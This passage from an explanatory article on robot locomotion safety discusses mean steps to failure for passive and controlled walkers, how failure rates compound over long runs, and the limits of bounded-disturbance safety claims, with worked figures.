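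Byl and Tedrake's calculations cut off the Gaussian distribution of slopes at 10° either side of the 8° mean, so the disturbance in the computed example is bounded. The wheel can still fail because the bound is too loose. Their formula for the wheel's speed shows that a single level step is enough to stop a wheel rolling at its usual speed, but that a wheel with any forward speed would roll for ever if the slope never fell below 4°. A limit of 4° either side of the mean would therefore give a safe set. That limit is much stricter than a long run requires. With the Gaussian slopes, about one step in 260 is flatter than 4°, and the wheel usually survives it.

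The second machine is a simple two-legged walker without a motor. On a constant slope of 4°, two versions with different weight distributions can both walk forever from suitable starting states, so each has a safe set. When the slope varies with a standard deviation of 0.5°, one takes 180,000 steps on average before falling and the other about 20. In their slides *Stability of passive dynamic walking on uneven terrain*, Byl and Tedrake therefore replace the question "Is your walker stable?" with "How stable is your walker?"

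The first version performs much worse when the standard deviation doubles to 1°. The published number is 390 steps in one caption and about 20 in another, and the paper does not explain the difference.

*On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) uses the same measure to compare two walkers, one of which stabilises its head. Both have stable gaits on flat ground, so flat ground does not show which is better. When the slopes are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with any non-zero spread, both walkers eventually fall, and the average number of steps before a fall can show a difference.

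Byl and Tedrake also used the measure to design controllers for a motorised walker. The height of the ground changed randomly at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A controller given only these statistics kept the walker going for about 76 steps on average, while one also given the height of the next step kept it going for 12,000. The second controller could adjust each step in advance because the next change in height was now part of the state instead of an unknown disturbance.

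The method also works for a learned controller. In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) trained a neural network to control a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. On flat ground without pushes, the robot's gait never settled into an exact rhythm, but the robot stayed within a limited range of states and appeared never to fall.

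They then added pushes of 1,000 newtons that lasted 0.008 seconds, enough to change the 70 kg robot's speed by about 0.1 m/s. The robot lasted about 32 gait cycles on average when a push came in 60% of cycles, and about 117 when a push came in 20%. Either way, it received roughly 20 pushes before it fell. The pushes were all the same size, so the disturbance was bounded, but the robot was still certain to fall eventually.

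A grid over this robot's 13 recorded variables would normally be far too large, so Talele and Byl listed only the states that the simulated robot reached. The list had 28,757 states, and its growth at finer resolution suggested that the robot's motion filled a region with only about four dimensions. The simulation included only four pushes, however, and a wider variety would probably take the robot to more states and make the list longer.

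### From ten seconds to an hour

A small risk of failure in a short run can become a near-certainty in a long one. An hour contains 360 runs of 10 seconds. If each has an independent 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the hour is 1 − 0.98³⁶⁰, or 99.9%. The figures in the table are calculated for independent runs and a robot that gets up and continues after each fall.

| Failure probability per 10-second run | Mean time between failures | At least one failure in an hour | In an 8-hour day | In 250 such days |
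|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 minutes | 99.9% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 2.8 hours | 30% | 94% | almost certain |
| 0.001% | 278 hours | 0.4% | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.00001% | 27,800 hours | 0.004% | 0.03% | 7% |

To show that the risk is at most 2% per hour, a tester would have to show that it is at most about 0.0056% per 10-second run. Doing so with 99.9% confidence takes about 123,000 failure-free runs, or 342 hours of testing.

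The table may be badly wrong for a real robot, because the second 10 seconds of a long run start wherever the first 10 ended. Suppose a set has 50 equally likely starts, and the robot always falls within 10 seconds from one of them and never does from the other 49. Ten-second tests from random starts then give a failure rate of 2%. But if every successful run ends at the bad start, the robot always falls within 20 seconds. Checking that the successful runs stayed inside the set would not have revealed the problem, because they all did.

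Tests can also overestimate the risk. If a robot falls only during an abrupt change of speed, and every test begins with such a change, an hour of steady walking may be much safer than 360 tests. Byl and Tedrake's results suggest that a walker's starting state often stops affecting its motion within a few steps. If so, the tester can let some runs continue well beyond that time and measure how often the robot falls from then on.

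Even this can miss slow changes, such as motors heating up or joints wearing. The tester can either include temperature and battery charge in the state or run tests as long as a real working shift.

### Whether a limit can make a robot safe by definition

In their 2021 paper on automated driving, Weng and colleagues assume that disturbances are bounded, which they argue is realistic for tyre friction, air resistance and road gradients. No road is infinitely steep, and no person can push with infinite force. A Gaussian distribution is less realistic in this respect because it has no bound. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it allows a push of 2 on the one-variable robot but gives it a probability below 10⁻⁸⁸, which no measurement could support.

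But a physical limit helps only if it is small enough. A car that can stop from 25 m/s in about 40 metres on a good road needs about 312 metres if ice reduces its braking to 1 m/s². If it can see only 100 metres ahead, it can stop within that distance on the good road but not on the ice, so 25 m/s isn't a safe speed for both roads even though the friction is bounded.

The maker can legitimately respond by excluding ice from the operational design domain. Lifts have a maximum load for the same reason, and nobody would call a lift unsafe just because its cable might break under ten times that load.

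The lift can also weigh its passengers and stay put if they are too heavy. A robot could measure a slope and stop before walking onto it. Such a limit is more than a definition because the machine helps to enforce it, provided that its sensors work and stopping is itself safe. But a robot cannot stop a passer-by from shoving it, so a limit on disturbances like this is a prediction about what will happen around the robot, and the proof of safety depends on that prediction.

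Bertsekas needs only the set of possible disturbances, not their probabilities, but he takes that set as given, so the mathematics does not establish how large a disturbance can be. Measurements cannot prove that no disturbance will ever exceed a given limit, because that is also a claim about every possible case.

Leaving rare events out of the claim also leaves them out of the recorded risk. Suppose people in a warehouse push a robot harder than its stated limit once a week, and the robot falls half the time. It then falls about once every two weeks, but the claim that it never falls within its limits is still true. If the maker can also change the limit after each fall, no fall can refute the claim.

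To prevent this, the maker can state the limit in measurable terms before testing, such as the momentum of an impact, and then record how often real use exceeds it. Suppose a proof shows that a robot never falls when pushes stay within the limit, and that pushes exceed the limit less than once in 1,000 hours. If the robot returns to its safe set after each push above the limit, it falls less than once in 1,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that pushes exceed the limit this rarely takes about 3,000 hours of measurements without a push above it.

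That is as long as it would take to show the same fall rate by running the robot without a fall. But after retraining the controller, the maker would need only a new proof, provided the new version doesn't change how people treat the robot.
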